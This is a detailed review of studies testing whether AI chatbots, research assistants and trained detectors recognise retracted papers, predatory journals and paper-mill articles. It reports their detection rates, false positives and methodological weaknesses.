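A reference can pass a check for invented citations and still not support a claim, because the journal has since retracted the paper. An AI system may fail to mention the retraction for several reasons. The model may never have learned of it in training. It may have learned of it, and confirm it when a user asks, but leave it out when answering a different question. Or the system may have a search tool that would find the retraction notice but not run the search. Most tests record only that the warning was missing, so finding the reason takes more work.

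### Grading retracted papers

In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model) to grade 217 articles, a task for which a retraction should matter a great deal. It used the four-level scale that British assessors use for university research, which runs from 1* to 4* ("world leading"). The model received only the title and abstract, and graded each article 30 times because its scores vary between attempts.

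The researchers chose 217 articles from a set of 56,705 retracted or questionable ones, favouring those with the most mentions in the news and on Wikipedia to give the model its best chance. The Swiss research magazine Horizons, in *AI doesn’t recognise when an article has been retracted*, describes all 217 as retracted, but Thelwall later put the number at 173. The rest included articles with corrections or expressions of concern, and a few that had been criticised only on sites such as PubPeer, where researchers comment on published work.

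None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or a relevant error, and 73% of the articles had average scores between 3* and 4*. The model's training data ended in October 2023, but that explains very little of this, since only eight of the articles drew their first serious criticism after that date.

The retractions might still have lowered some scores without being mentioned in the reports. Twenty-seven articles averaged below 2.5*, visibly lower than the others. The reports mostly criticised these articles for weak research or a lack of originality. For five, they called the topic controversial, as with hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19.

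Because of an error in preparing the data, the model received two further articles with a retraction notice instead of an abstract. They averaged 1.01* and 1.13*, close to the minimum. The model may respond to a retraction notice when it is part of the text being graded, but a notice describes no research, so it would probably score badly for that reason alone.

Thelwall told The Scientist, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team wondered whether ChatGPT would report retractions or filter out the retracted papers. The grading task can't test for filtering, because the researchers supplied the abstracts. Their questions about 61 claims from retracted papers come closer to testing for it, because the model had to answer from what it had learned.

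About two-thirds of the answers were positive. Of all answers, 43.8% described the claim as true or probably true, 9.5% as consistent with research, and 13.0% as partly true. Only 22.7% described it as false, unsupported or not established, and the rest as uncertain or debated. These categories are fairly rough, as two people who sorted the answers independently reached only moderate agreement.

The model endorsed 12 of the 61 claims every time. It also endorsed a claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah, although the only fossil of that species is a forgery and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. It did better on prominent health topics. It consistently cast doubt on only five claims, three of them about COVID-19, which suggests that heavy public discussion or deliberate safeguards had some effect.

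The test lacks a comparison with claims from sound papers. If the model also endorsed two-thirds of those, the retractions made no difference to its answers, but if it endorsed 90%, it had learned something about the retractions.

### Asking about the retraction directly

A model may fail to mention a retraction only because it wasn't asked about it. Thelwall therefore asked three open models directly about retraction, using the 161 articles from the earlier collection that journals had retracted before October 2023. The models were OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 70B. None had internet access, but their training data all ended at least about nine months after the last retraction.

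GPT OSS identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 25 (16%) and DeepSeek 19 (12%). All three flagged 14 of the same articles, when fewer than one would be expected by chance if each model had flagged articles independently, so they were not guessing. Evidently, a few scandals had received enough coverage for every model to recognise them. Consulting several models would help very little, since together the three identified 36 retractions, only seven more than GPT OSS alone.

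Even when a model was right about the retraction, its detailed explanation was usually wrong. Gemma correctly flagged a famous *Nature* paper on superconductivity as retracted, but gave data fabrication and doubts about reproducibility as the reasons. According to the official notice, the paper misdescribed the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. The models also got journal names wrong, and almost always got the volume number wrong. Only some reasons for retraction undermine a paper's findings, so a made-up reason could lead a reader to discard a sound result or wrongly accuse someone of fraud.

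The wording of the question may have made the models seem less able to recognise retractions than they were. Thelwall told them to answer about each article "from its title and abstract". When a model denied a retraction, it often explained that the text it had received didn't mention one. That is a reasonable reading of the instruction, and such an answer doesn't show whether the model could have recalled the retraction. Asking the same question without that phrase would show how much of the failure comes from the prompt.

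A recognition test also needs to count false positives, sound papers that a model wrongly labels as retracted. Otherwise a model could get a perfect score by labelling every paper as retracted. Thelwall gave the models 34,070 articles from eight MDPI journals. With the full text, they produced 55 false positives among about 49,000 usable answers, a rate of 0.11%. With only titles and abstracts, they produced 28, or about 0.06%. Nearly half of the full-text requests produced no answer or one in the wrong format, so the true rate is less certain than these figures look.

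False positives were rare but sometimes elaborate. For one sound article in *Fractal and Fractional*, a model invented an entire retraction notice, attributed it to a different journal and falsely alleged that the article had copied equations and figures from earlier papers. A follow-up test suggested that errors in the articles did not trigger such claims.

The MDPI collection inadvertently included three retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED" at the start of its title. When given the full texts, the models recognised the retractions in eight of nine attempts. Evidently, they easily recognise a retraction when the text contains the warning, but rarely do so from memory.

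The low false positive rate may not hold for other kinds of paper. The retracted articles were famous, while most of the MDPI articles had attracted little discussion. A model that associates controversy with retraction would do well on this comparison, but might wrongly flag a famous paper that was heavily criticised but never retracted. A harder test would use sound papers that resemble the retracted ones.

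### Checking a list of references

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a 2025 test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, the same list of 132 references and asked which ones had been retracted. Fifty were the most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher who has more retractions than anyone else on the site's leaderboard. Another 50 were his most cited papers that had not been retracted, and the remaining 32 were by other authors named J. Boldt.

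On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. The difference suggests that they relied partly on the author's name. Without other information, this is sensible, because a paper by Boldt is more likely to be retracted than one by an unknown author. But the chatbots presented this suspicion as a fact about a particular paper.

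Some of the papers counted as sound may later be retracted. Retraction Watch's *Now, 240* reports that journals are still retracting Boldt's work more than a decade after the scandal. A journal recently retracted a 2006 review because several of the key studies it relied on had been retracted. A chatbot that flagged such a paper in early 2025 was wrong about its status, though the suspicion was reasonable.

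Three months after the first round, the researchers tested seven of the chatbots again. Some answers now put papers in an intermediate category, with phrases such as "worth double-checking". Konradin Metze, the lead author, told Retraction Watch that hedging like this is useless in practice. That seems too harsh, because a reader has to look up every flagged paper anyway, and a list of likely retractions could save time if it contains most of the retracted papers and is much shorter than the whole bibliography. Hedging would be a problem mainly if it covered nearly every paper.

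The usefulness of a flag depends heavily on what share of the papers are retracted. In Metze's list, 50 of the 132 were, far more than in a normal bibliography. The table instead applies two sets of error rates to a researcher's hypothetical list of 1,000 references, 10 of them retracted. The first set combines GPT OSS's detection rate with the 0.11% false positive rate from Thelwall's test. The second rounds the chatbots' detection rate up to 50% and uses the 4.5% false positive rate for Boldt's namesakes.

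| | 18% detection, 0.11% false positives | 50% detection, 4.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers found | about 2 | 5 |
| Retracted papers missed | about 8 | 5 |
| Sound papers flagged | about 1 | about 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 62% | about 10% |

The false positives come from the 990 sound papers, so even a small error rate produces many of them:

990 × 4.5% ≈ 45, compared with 10 × 50% = 5.

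With the second set of rates, the system finds more retractions, but the researcher has to look up about 50 papers to confirm five. That is still ten times better than picking papers at random. With either set, a paper the system doesn't flag may still be retracted. The chance falls only from 1% before the check to about 0.8% with the first set of rates and 0.5% with the second.

The figures in both columns are rough. The detection rates come from famous retractions, and models are less likely to have learned about the obscure ones that a normal bibliography would contain. The 4.5% may be too high for most lists, because it comes from authors who share a name with a man notorious for retractions.

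Mike Thelwall told Retraction Watch that a conscientious author might give a chatbot a reference list to avoid checking every entry by hand. Judging by the figures, that author would probably miss most of the retracted papers and wrongly suspect some others.

### Five questions for search tools

People who use chatbots for research usually start with a topic instead of a finished list. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, followed that process with five questions about each of 15 retracted articles:

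1. Give an overview of publications on the article's keywords.
2. Give relevant articles on the same keywords.
3. Summarise the article, identified by title and authors.
4. Is the article retracted?
5. Why is it retracted?

Ten of the articles were the world's most cited retracted papers, including Andrew Wakefield's 1998 *Lancet* paper on children with developmental disorders and an early trial of hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. Journals had retracted the other five shortly before 23 May 2025. Between June and September 2025, the researchers put each question twice to the free versions of six general chatbots and three research assistants, which are tools for finding and summarising papers.

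A tool got credit for an article only if all five answers were correct. This is a strict rule. If a tool answered each question correctly 88% of the time, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all five right for only

0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 53%

of the articles. That is ChatGPT 5's actual score, 8 out of 15. Its mistakes were probably related, since a tool that is unaware of a retraction will tend to fail several questions at once, so its real accuracy on single questions could be quite different. The rule was also strict about wording. An answer that called a retracted paper "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted counted as wrong.

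The table shows this score and the result for the two overview questions, where mentioning the retracted article without a warning counted as an error. The last column gives the share of questions whose answers were rated differently when the question was repeated.

| Tool | All five correct (of 15) | Unflagged in overview (of 15) | Rating changed on repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
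| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace (research) | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS (research) | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus (research) | 0 | 6 | 25% |

The test's 15 articles are too few to rank the chatbots reliably. ChatGPT 5's 53% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 75%. The gap between the general chatbots and the research assistants is harder to attribute to chance.

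The overview questions don't explain why ScienceOS did worse than Claude. Both included an unflagged retracted article in six overviews, as did Consensus, but Claude still got seven articles fully right. ScienceOS passed the overview stage for nine articles, then failed each of them on the summary, the status or the reason. Labenbacher and colleagues write that most systems gave wrong or incomplete answers when asked about an article's status. They suggest that research assistants may rely on fixed databases that miss recent retractions, but their test can't confirm this. An old database also wouldn't easily explain failures on Wakefield's paper, which was retracted long ago.

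A good result on the overview questions is also ambiguous, because a tool passed if it left out the retracted article, whether it had filtered the article out or never found it. Copilot did best on these questions, with two errors, but was fully correct on only four articles. To check how well the tools could find papers, the researchers later asked them about comparable articles that had not been retracted. The tools found up to 90% of them, but by then they were running newer versions.

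The questions about status have a different weakness. The researchers never asked whether a sound article was retracted, so a tool that always answered "yes" would have passed question four every time. Question five also reveals the answer to question four, because it assumes the article was retracted. A better test would include sound articles and ask why journals had retracted them too. A tool that invented a reason, as Thelwall's models sometimes did, would fail.

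In their preprint, Labenbacher and colleagues also tested OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals, on the 13 medical articles. They report that it did well on topic overviews but was fully correct on only two articles.

### Answers that use retracted findings

A user who asks about a disease won't usually ask whether the underlying papers have been retracted, so a chatbot has to give the warning unprompted. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, using 93 retracted stem cell papers. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question, such as which study concludes that a certain treatment may help against a brain tumour, and put it to three chatbots.

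| Model | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Made up a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT warned the user in about 62% of the answers that relied on a retracted paper, and Grok in about 46%. These are the highest rates of unprompted warnings in any of the tests, but the choice of papers may have raised them. Yao and colleagues found the papers by searching PubMed for titles that contained "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that retrieved a paper's PubMed record would almost certainly have retrieved the word too.

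DeepSeek used almost no retracted papers, but only because it answered with invented ones, so it would rank best if tools were judged by how rarely they use retracted work.

None of the chatbots flagged any of 20 sound papers from the same journals. This suggests that false positives are uncommon, but the evidence is weak because a chatbot that wrongly flags 10% of sound papers would flag none of 20 about one time in eight.

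An earlier study by some of the same researchers asked ChatGPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. The chatbot referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted on the blog beSpacific. The wide gap between 5 of 21 and 74 of 93 is probably partly due to the questions. A request for "the study that concludes" something directs a chatbot to a specific paper, whereas a question about the science can be answered from any relevant paper. Labenbacher and colleagues say the imaging study found unflagged references in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to reconcile with five cases in 21.

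MIT Technology Review gave questions based on the same 21 papers to four research tools in June 2025. Elicit's answers referred to 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity's to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA's to 17 and Consensus's to 18. None of the tools mentioned a retraction. Christian Salem, a cofounder of Consensus, said the company had lacked good retraction data until recently and had since added some. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only 5 of the papers. Results for a live product can therefore be out of date within weeks. Labenbacher and colleagues were collecting their answers that same summer.

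*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well AI research systems handle retracted work:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support).

A report with 40 supporting citations, two of them to unflagged retracted papers, would score 1 − 2/40 = 0.95, even if those two papers were the only evidence for its main conclusion. The paper acknowledges that scores will be high on most topics because retracted papers are rare, and that the measure becomes informative on contested topics, where they are concentrated. The score also needs a separate measure of whether the references exist, because invented references like DeepSeek's would otherwise look like good behaviour again.

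### Where the warning gets lost

Aaron Tay, a librarian who writes about academic search, looked more closely at how individual tools go wrong. His informal tests each used one or two papers and a handful of queries, so they can't show how often a tool fails. They are useful because he compared what a tool had in its records with what it wrote.

Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares two papers from 2020. One, a study of mentorship published in *Nature Communications*, drew heavy criticism before its retraction. After a reader found errors in the other paper's analysis, its authors and journal quietly withdrew it in 2021. It had received one post on Retraction Watch and no mentions in other journal articles.

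Ai2 ScholarQA described the criticism and retraction of the mentorship study, but summarised the lesser-known retracted paper without a warning. Tay suspects that its information about the mentorship retraction came from other articles that discussed it, and there were no such articles about the lesser-known paper. Undermind, another research tool, missed the mentorship retraction but recognised the other one, because its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title.

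In other cases, tools seemed to have information about a retraction but left it out of their answers. The research tool scite listed the mentorship study as retracted in its search results, but its assistant summarised the study without mentioning the retraction. Tay also uploaded PDFs of a retracted paper to several tools and asked for a summary. ChatGPT with OpenAI's o3 model, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM gave no warning even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across its pages. Tay says tools often overlook the stamp unless the user asks whether the paper is retracted.

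When o3 was given the same PDF without the stamp, nothing in the file stated that the paper was retracted. o3 had a search tool but summarised the paper without checking. When Tay used the "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which run many web searches before writing a report, both found the Retraction Watch post and mentioned the retraction.

An experimenter could separate the three failures by giving one model the same paper three times. With search switched off, the experimenter would first request a summary, then ask directly whether a journal has retracted the paper, and finally repeat that question with search switched on. If the model mentions the retraction only when asked, it had the information and left it out. If it needs the search, it lacked the information but could find it. If it fails even with search, the notice is hard to find or the model can't connect it to the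 paper. Labenbacher and colleagues already have most of what this test needs, since their tools summarised each article before answering a question about its status. Publishing those two results side by side for each tool would show how often it could confirm a retraction that its summary had left out.

### Tests of newer models

Nearly all of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. Thelwall's April 2026 paper used models that were already behind the leading ones, and *Dead Science Walking*, from June 2026, bases its case on two of the 2025 studies. It reports that three chatbots used 84 of the 93 stem-cell papers, but 84 is the number used by at least one of the three. It also doesn't mention how often the chatbots warned the user.

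HoangHa's *retraction*, a dataset on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains answers that newer models gave in February and March 2026 about both retracted and sound papers, but its description includes no accuracy figures. GPT-5.2, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro and the large open model Qwen3.5-397B each have 4,775 answers, all without web access. One smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, has separate sets of answers with and without the web. This comparison is needed to tell whether a model lacks information about a retraction or fails to look for it.

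A literature search found no published figures on how often the leading models of 2026 recognise retracted papers. They may do better than GPT-4o-mini, because many now search the web routinely, and Tay's results suggest that a thorough search finds even quiet retractions. But this is not enough evidence to conclude that the problem has gone away.

In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) offer an anecdote from October 2026. They asked ChatGPT whether there is any trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a peer-reviewed study by Brian Wansink, a former Cornell food researcher, as "the most directly relevant". The journal had retracted that study in April 2017, but ChatGPT didn't mention the retraction. When asked about TIGIT, a molecule that regulates the immune response, ChatGPT similarly recommended a 2015 paper that the *Journal of Clinical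 Investigation* had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data.

Both users had asked for trustworthy work, so the retractions were relevant, and the Wansink case was more than nine years old. But the authors chose to publish these two answers, and they don't name the version of ChatGPT that gave them. The answers show that the failure still happens, but not how often it happens or whether ChatGPT ran a search before it answered.

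## Tests of whether AI systems recognise predatory journals and paper-mill articles

ChatGPT could have found a retraction notice for Wansink's study, but most articles from predatory journals and paper mills have none. To recognise these articles, an AI system must either assess the journal or paper on its own or rely on a list someone else has compiled.

### How much fraud has no notice

Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, combined several expert-compiled lists of suspected paper-mill articles. The experts had mostly looked for content shared by papers that should have had nothing in common. Journals had retracted 8,589 (28.7%) of the 29,956 suspected articles that the researchers could match to a large bibliographic database. From current trends, the researchers estimate that only about 25% of suspected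 paper-mill articles will ever be retracted.

The number of suspected paper-mill articles published each year has been doubling every 1.5 years, retracted articles every 3.3 years, and all articles every 15 years. At those rates, suspected articles would increase 16-fold in six years and retracted ones about 3.5-fold. Some of the growth may come from more people looking for fraud, and Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that fraud may always have been common.

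Estimates of the number of fake papers vary because nobody can say for certain which papers came from a mill. *Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that 107,800 biomedical articles in 2023 were fake, which is 5.8% of the total and 19 times the number of biomedical retractions that year. Another published estimate for biology and medicine is 3%. By either estimate, a fact-checker that removed every retracted paper would still keep most of the fake ones.

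Major journal indexes can drop a journal for bad practices, but they are also slow to do so. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, an organisation whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. The index Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. In May 2021, ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its website and later replaced them with new ones. A list of bad journals will therefore tend to name journals that sellers such as ARDA have already stopped using.

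### Lists that disagree

*Predatory publishing lists* (Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten lists of predatory journals and publishers. The shortest has 24 journals and the longest 29,020. Only four state their criteria, and only one clearly explains how a journal can get off the list. The reviewers have an interest in the subject because their affiliations include the organisation that runs one of the lists.

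The librarian Jeffrey Beall started the best-known list of predatory journals in 2008 and took it down in 2017, and anonymous successors now maintain it. *Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* compared it with a much longer list from the company Cabell's, using data from December 2018. Only 234 of Beall's 1,404 journals (16.7%) were also on Cabell's list. Another 41 were in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which is supposed to include only journals that meet its standards. A journal missing from a list of predatory journals isn't necessarily sound, because the compilers may never have examined it.

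Some of the disagreement came from plain mistakes. Cabell's list and the DOAJ had 37 journals in common, but the company later told the researchers that the list they had downloaded contained errors. When they repeated the comparison with a corrected list, 11 of the 37 were no longer on it, as Strinzel, Severin and colleagues (2022) report in *Correction for Strinzel et al.*

The number of journals identified as predatory can depend heavily on which list is used. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* describes yearly checks of a Flemish database of research in the social sciences and humanities. The check for 2006–2015 used Beall's lists and found 185 suspect journals, containing 501 publications. The next check, for 2007–2016, used Cabell's list and found 65 journals, containing 91 publications. The two periods share nine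 of their ten years, so most of the fall must be due to the change of list. A chatbot tested against these two lists could get very different scores for the same answers.

Jamaluddin, Goh and colleagues (2026) write in *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* that poor language and crude websites used to give many predatory journals away, but that AI can now quickly produce a polished site with convincing policies. They also warn that a journal can appear in PubMed without having passed the scientific review required for MEDLINE, the selective index within it. A fact-checker that treats a PubMed listing as proof of quality is therefore mistaken.

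### What ChatGPT knew about journals in 2023

Dadkhah, Oermann and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis Unreliability of ChatGPT for Journal Evaluation*, asked ChatGPT about predatory journals and about hijacked journals, which are fake websites that copy real journals to collect their authors' fees. They submitted the web address of every site on Retraction Watch's list of hijacked journals, and ChatGPT described about 30% of them as reputable. They also submitted the names of 100 journals and 50 publishers sampled from Beall's list. They report that 28% of the responses mistakenly recommended predatory journals.

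When asked whether the site hfsp-journal.org was authentic, ChatGPT answered that it was and described a peer-reviewed journal published by the Human Frontier Science Program, an international body that funds research. The organisation is real, but it has published a warning about the fake site. ChatGPT apparently matched the name to the real journal and described that instead of the website, a confusion that journal hijackers rely on.

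The test included no sound journals, so it can't show whether ChatGPT could tell them from predatory ones. The 28% also depends on Beall's list being right about the journals it names.

These figures describe the ChatGPT of 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current chatbots, many of which can search for a journal or open its website. Search could help with well-known cases, because warnings about them are online, but it could also lead a chatbot to the journal's own polished pages. The more recent experiment by Khan and colleagues left out predatory journals, so it doesn't show whether newer chatbots recognise them.

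A question that gives only a journal's name mostly tests whether a chatbot knows the journal's reputation, rather than whether it can judge the journal's practices. Some practices, such as publishing articles outside the journal's stated subject, could be noticed by a chatbot that had never heard of the journal. Richardson and colleagues found an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV/AIDS care. In five journals from ARDA's list that they inspected closely, between 34.0% and 98.7% of the articles were outside the journal's stated subject.

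A better test would give a model a journal's name alone, then its fees, editorial board, review times and recent article titles without the name, and then everything together. It would also need to include sound journals, some of them obscure and from poorer countries, since a model might otherwise score well by flagging every unfamiliar journal. A model that did well only when given the name would probably fail on new journals.

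### Screening journals by machine

Zhuang, Liang and Acuna (2025), in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals*, trained a program to identify questionable open-access journals. According to Particle.news' *AI Screens Open-Access Journals, Flags 1,000+ as Questionable in Science Advances Study*, its training examples were 12,869 journals that the DOAJ had vetted and 2,536 that it had removed for breaking its quality rules. They then ran the program on 15,191 open-access journals.

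The program flagged 1,437 journals as questionable. An estimated 345 of these were false positives, and the program missed an estimated 1,782 questionable journals. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports about 350 false positives and says the figure came from a review by human experts.

These numbers imply that 1,092 flags were correct, which is 76% of all flags. But the program found only 1,092 of 2,874 questionable journals:

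1,092 / (1,092 + 1,782) ≈ 38%.

A flag from this program is therefore fairly strong evidence against a journal. The absence of a flag is weak evidence in a journal's favour because, by the same estimates, 13% of the unflagged journals were questionable, compared with about 19% of all the journals.

Enssib's *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle aider à détecter les revues aux pratiques discutables* points out that users can adjust the program to raise fewer false alarms, but it then misses more bad journals. The right setting depends on the use. A librarian who checks each flag by hand can tolerate false alarms, but a fact-checker that silently discards every article from a flagged journal would lose sound research. Daniel Acuña, who led the study, recommends that people make the final decision. The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time* discloses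 that he founded a company that sells research-integrity tools.

An earlier program learned from the wording of journal websites. In *An open automation system for predatory journal detection*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) used 833 blacklisted and 1,213 whitelisted entries to find words and phrases that might indicate a predatory journal. These phrases may soon stop being useful if publishers now write their websites with AI.

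### Predicting retraction

Other detectors judge single articles. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a biomedical article has been retracted. They took their labels from PubMed, which marks retracted publications. The model reads an article's title and abstract, and the names and reputation ratings of its authors, institutions and journal. About a quarter of the 10,000 training articles had been retracted. They tested the model on 500 other articles about various diseases, and on 1,192 about four types of cancer that they had kept out of the training set.

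They report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of retracted articles that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Pub-Guard-LLM's F1 score averaged 76.2% over the five test sets and was 68.6% on the general one, which has 112 retracted articles and 388 others. An F1 score doesn't determine the false positive rate. A score of 68.6% could mean that the model found 77 of the retracted articles and wrongly flagged 35 others, a false positive rate of 9%, or that it found 101 and wrongly flagged 81, a rate of 21%. Far fewer than a quarter of articles in the ordinary literature are retracted, so either rate would make most flags there wrong.

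Four open models that had no training for this task averaged between 16.9% and 48.5%. Three of them did worse than a program that labelled every article as retracted, which would have averaged about 47%. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues observe that models tuned to follow instructions tend to call every article sound. All four models were small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems would do.

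Much of Pub-Guard-LLM's success depends on reputation ratings. Without them, its average score fell to 66.5%. The researchers also compared its verdicts on articles with similar content, and detected bias linked to low journal reputation in 46.1% of 2,192 articles. When they gave the model related sound articles for comparison, detected bias cases of all kinds fell by 81.5%, but its F1 score fell to 49.9%, barely better than flagging every article. Having two versions of the model argue for and against each article worked better, reducing bias cases by 30.5% while the score fell only to 73.5%.

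Judging a study by its journal's reputation is reasonable when little else is known. But it doesn't help identify a paper-mill article in a respected journal, and it counts against a careful study by unknown authors in a minor one.

Pub-Guard-LLM also writes an explanation for each verdict, which could make a wrong verdict more persuasive. It learned to do this from a larger model that had been given the correct label and told to make "a firm case" for it. When GPT-4o graded explanations for relevance and coherence, only OpenScholar beat Pub-Guard-LLM, even though OpenScholar's verdicts had the lowest F1 score of all, 16.9%.

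The labels group fraud with honest error and ethical breaches, and they class fraudulent articles as sound unless a journal has retracted them.

### Screening cancer research for paper-mill text

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower label. The researchers took 2,202 cancer papers whose retractions the Retraction Watch database attributes to paper mills, and an equal number of presumably genuine papers. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to tell the two groups apart from titles and abstracts. Mills often reuse a template and change only the gene or the type of cancer, so the researchers expected the wording of mill papers to be recognisable.

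| Test set | Paper-mill papers detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers kept out of training, with controls | 239 of 276 (87%) | 12 of 275 (4%) |
| Suspected papers found by image experts, with controls | 2,698 of 3,094 (87%) | 27 of 3,100 (1%) |

The second set is the more convincing test because experts had identified those papers by their manipulated images rather than their wording. The model also flagged 72% of 873 papers that earlier researchers had criticised for wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines. Some of these errors may be honest mistakes, so the model should not be expected to flag every paper.

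Scancar and colleagues then screened 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245, or 9.87%. This count includes false positives and leaves out mill papers the model missed, so it is not an estimate of how many came from mills. If the error rates in the table held for the whole literature, the true share would be about 7% with the first set of rates and 10% with the second.

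The percentage of flagged papers that really come from paper mills depends on the same unknown share. The next table gives this percentage, assuming that the model detects 87% of paper-mill papers.

| True share of paper-mill papers | 4% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

The false positive rates may understate how often the model wrongly flags ordinary papers. The researchers needed controls that were very unlikely to come from a mill, so they chose papers from four elite journals, including *Cell*, and from Norway, Sweden, Finland and Taiwan. A paper by an honest team at a provincial Chinese hospital probably differs from these in topic and style, and the model might flag it for that reason. The model flagged 36% of all cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States.

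Scancar and colleagues are less worried about this bias because 90% of the paper-mill papers that the model missed were from China, compared with 47% of all papers in the test sets. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because half of the papers in the test sets were controls and few of those were Chinese, so roughly 90% of the paper-mill papers must have been Chinese. The model's misses would therefore be about 90% Chinese even if nationality had no effect on it. Testing the model on ordinary Chinese papers that experts had verified would show whether it is biased, and the researchers suggest collecting more of these.

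The results are also evidence against relying on a journal's prestige. The model flagged more than 10% of the cancer papers published in 2022 by journals in the top tenth by impact factor.

### Fraud that nobody has caught

All of these detectors learn from journals or papers already identified as bad, which may be unusually easy to catch. *Quantitative research assessment* notes that retracted paper-mill articles may be those with the most obvious fabrication.

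An example with partly invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 paper-mill articles and journals have retracted 290 of them, close to the share that Richardson and colleagues found. A detector trained on retracted articles finds 87% of those 290, or about 252. If the other 710 use different templates and the detector finds only 40% of them, or 284, it finds about 54% of all the paper-mill articles. A test on retracted articles alone would still show 87%.

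The model did equally well on the image experts' papers, which people had caught in another way, and this is some evidence against a gap this large. But both groups of papers were mostly Chinese and covered similar topics, such as microRNAs and lung cancer. Both could be missing papers from mills that work in other fields or that sell papers without suspicious images.

Paper mills also change their methods. The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have become better at stopping mills, that databases may not yet list all the recent papers, or that mills may have switched to new templates after generative AI arrived. If mills did switch, the decline would mean that the model is missing their papers. Three journals now use the model to screen submissions, but people make the decisions. The journals don't tell authors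 when a submission is flagged, so that mills can't learn which wording to avoid.

### Asking a model to find the flaw

A user without a trained detector might give a paper to a chatbot and ask what is wrong with it. Thelwall tested this approach on the articles from eight MDPI journals that he had used to measure false claims of retraction. He gave the same three models the full texts and asked whether each article contained "clear errors" in its methods, telling them to leave out anything they were unsure about.

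| Model | Articles said to contain clear errors (lowest and highest journal) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% to 100% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 58% to 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 58% to 86% |

The percentages leave out replies that gave no clear yes or no, which were common only for DeepSeek. The results varied more by model than by journal. Thelwall looked at some of the supposed errors in 30 articles and found that some were not errors and others were trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Two were plausible but too complex for him to be sure.

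The test included no known frauds, but Gemma's answers could hardly have identified any, because it reported clear errors in at least 97% of the articles, nearly all of which are presumably genuine. Even if it reported clear errors in every fraudulent paper, the likelihood ratio would be at most 100/97, or about 1.03. A report of errors would then raise the probability that a paper is fraudulent from 10% to at most 10.3%. GPT OSS did best on the journal *Humanities*, where it reported errors in 58% of articles. Even if it never missed a fraud, the ratio there would be about 1.7, which would raise a 10% probability to about 16%.

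Searching for errors is also an indirect way to look for fabrication. An invented trial can have a perfect design because nobody has to recruit patients, while an honest trial often has missing data and awkward compromises. A model that looks for weak methods may therefore criticise the honest paper more. Newer models may be more selective about what they call a clear error, but they would have the same difficulty with carefully fabricated data.

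### Predatory journals in AI answers

None of these studies counted how often AI answers cite predatory journals, so they do not measure the link between the journals and misled users. Researchers have counted citations to such journals in other settings. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* started with 26 medical journals from OMICS, a publisher the US Federal Trade Commission recognised as predatory, and checked each journal's website for signs such as false impact factors.

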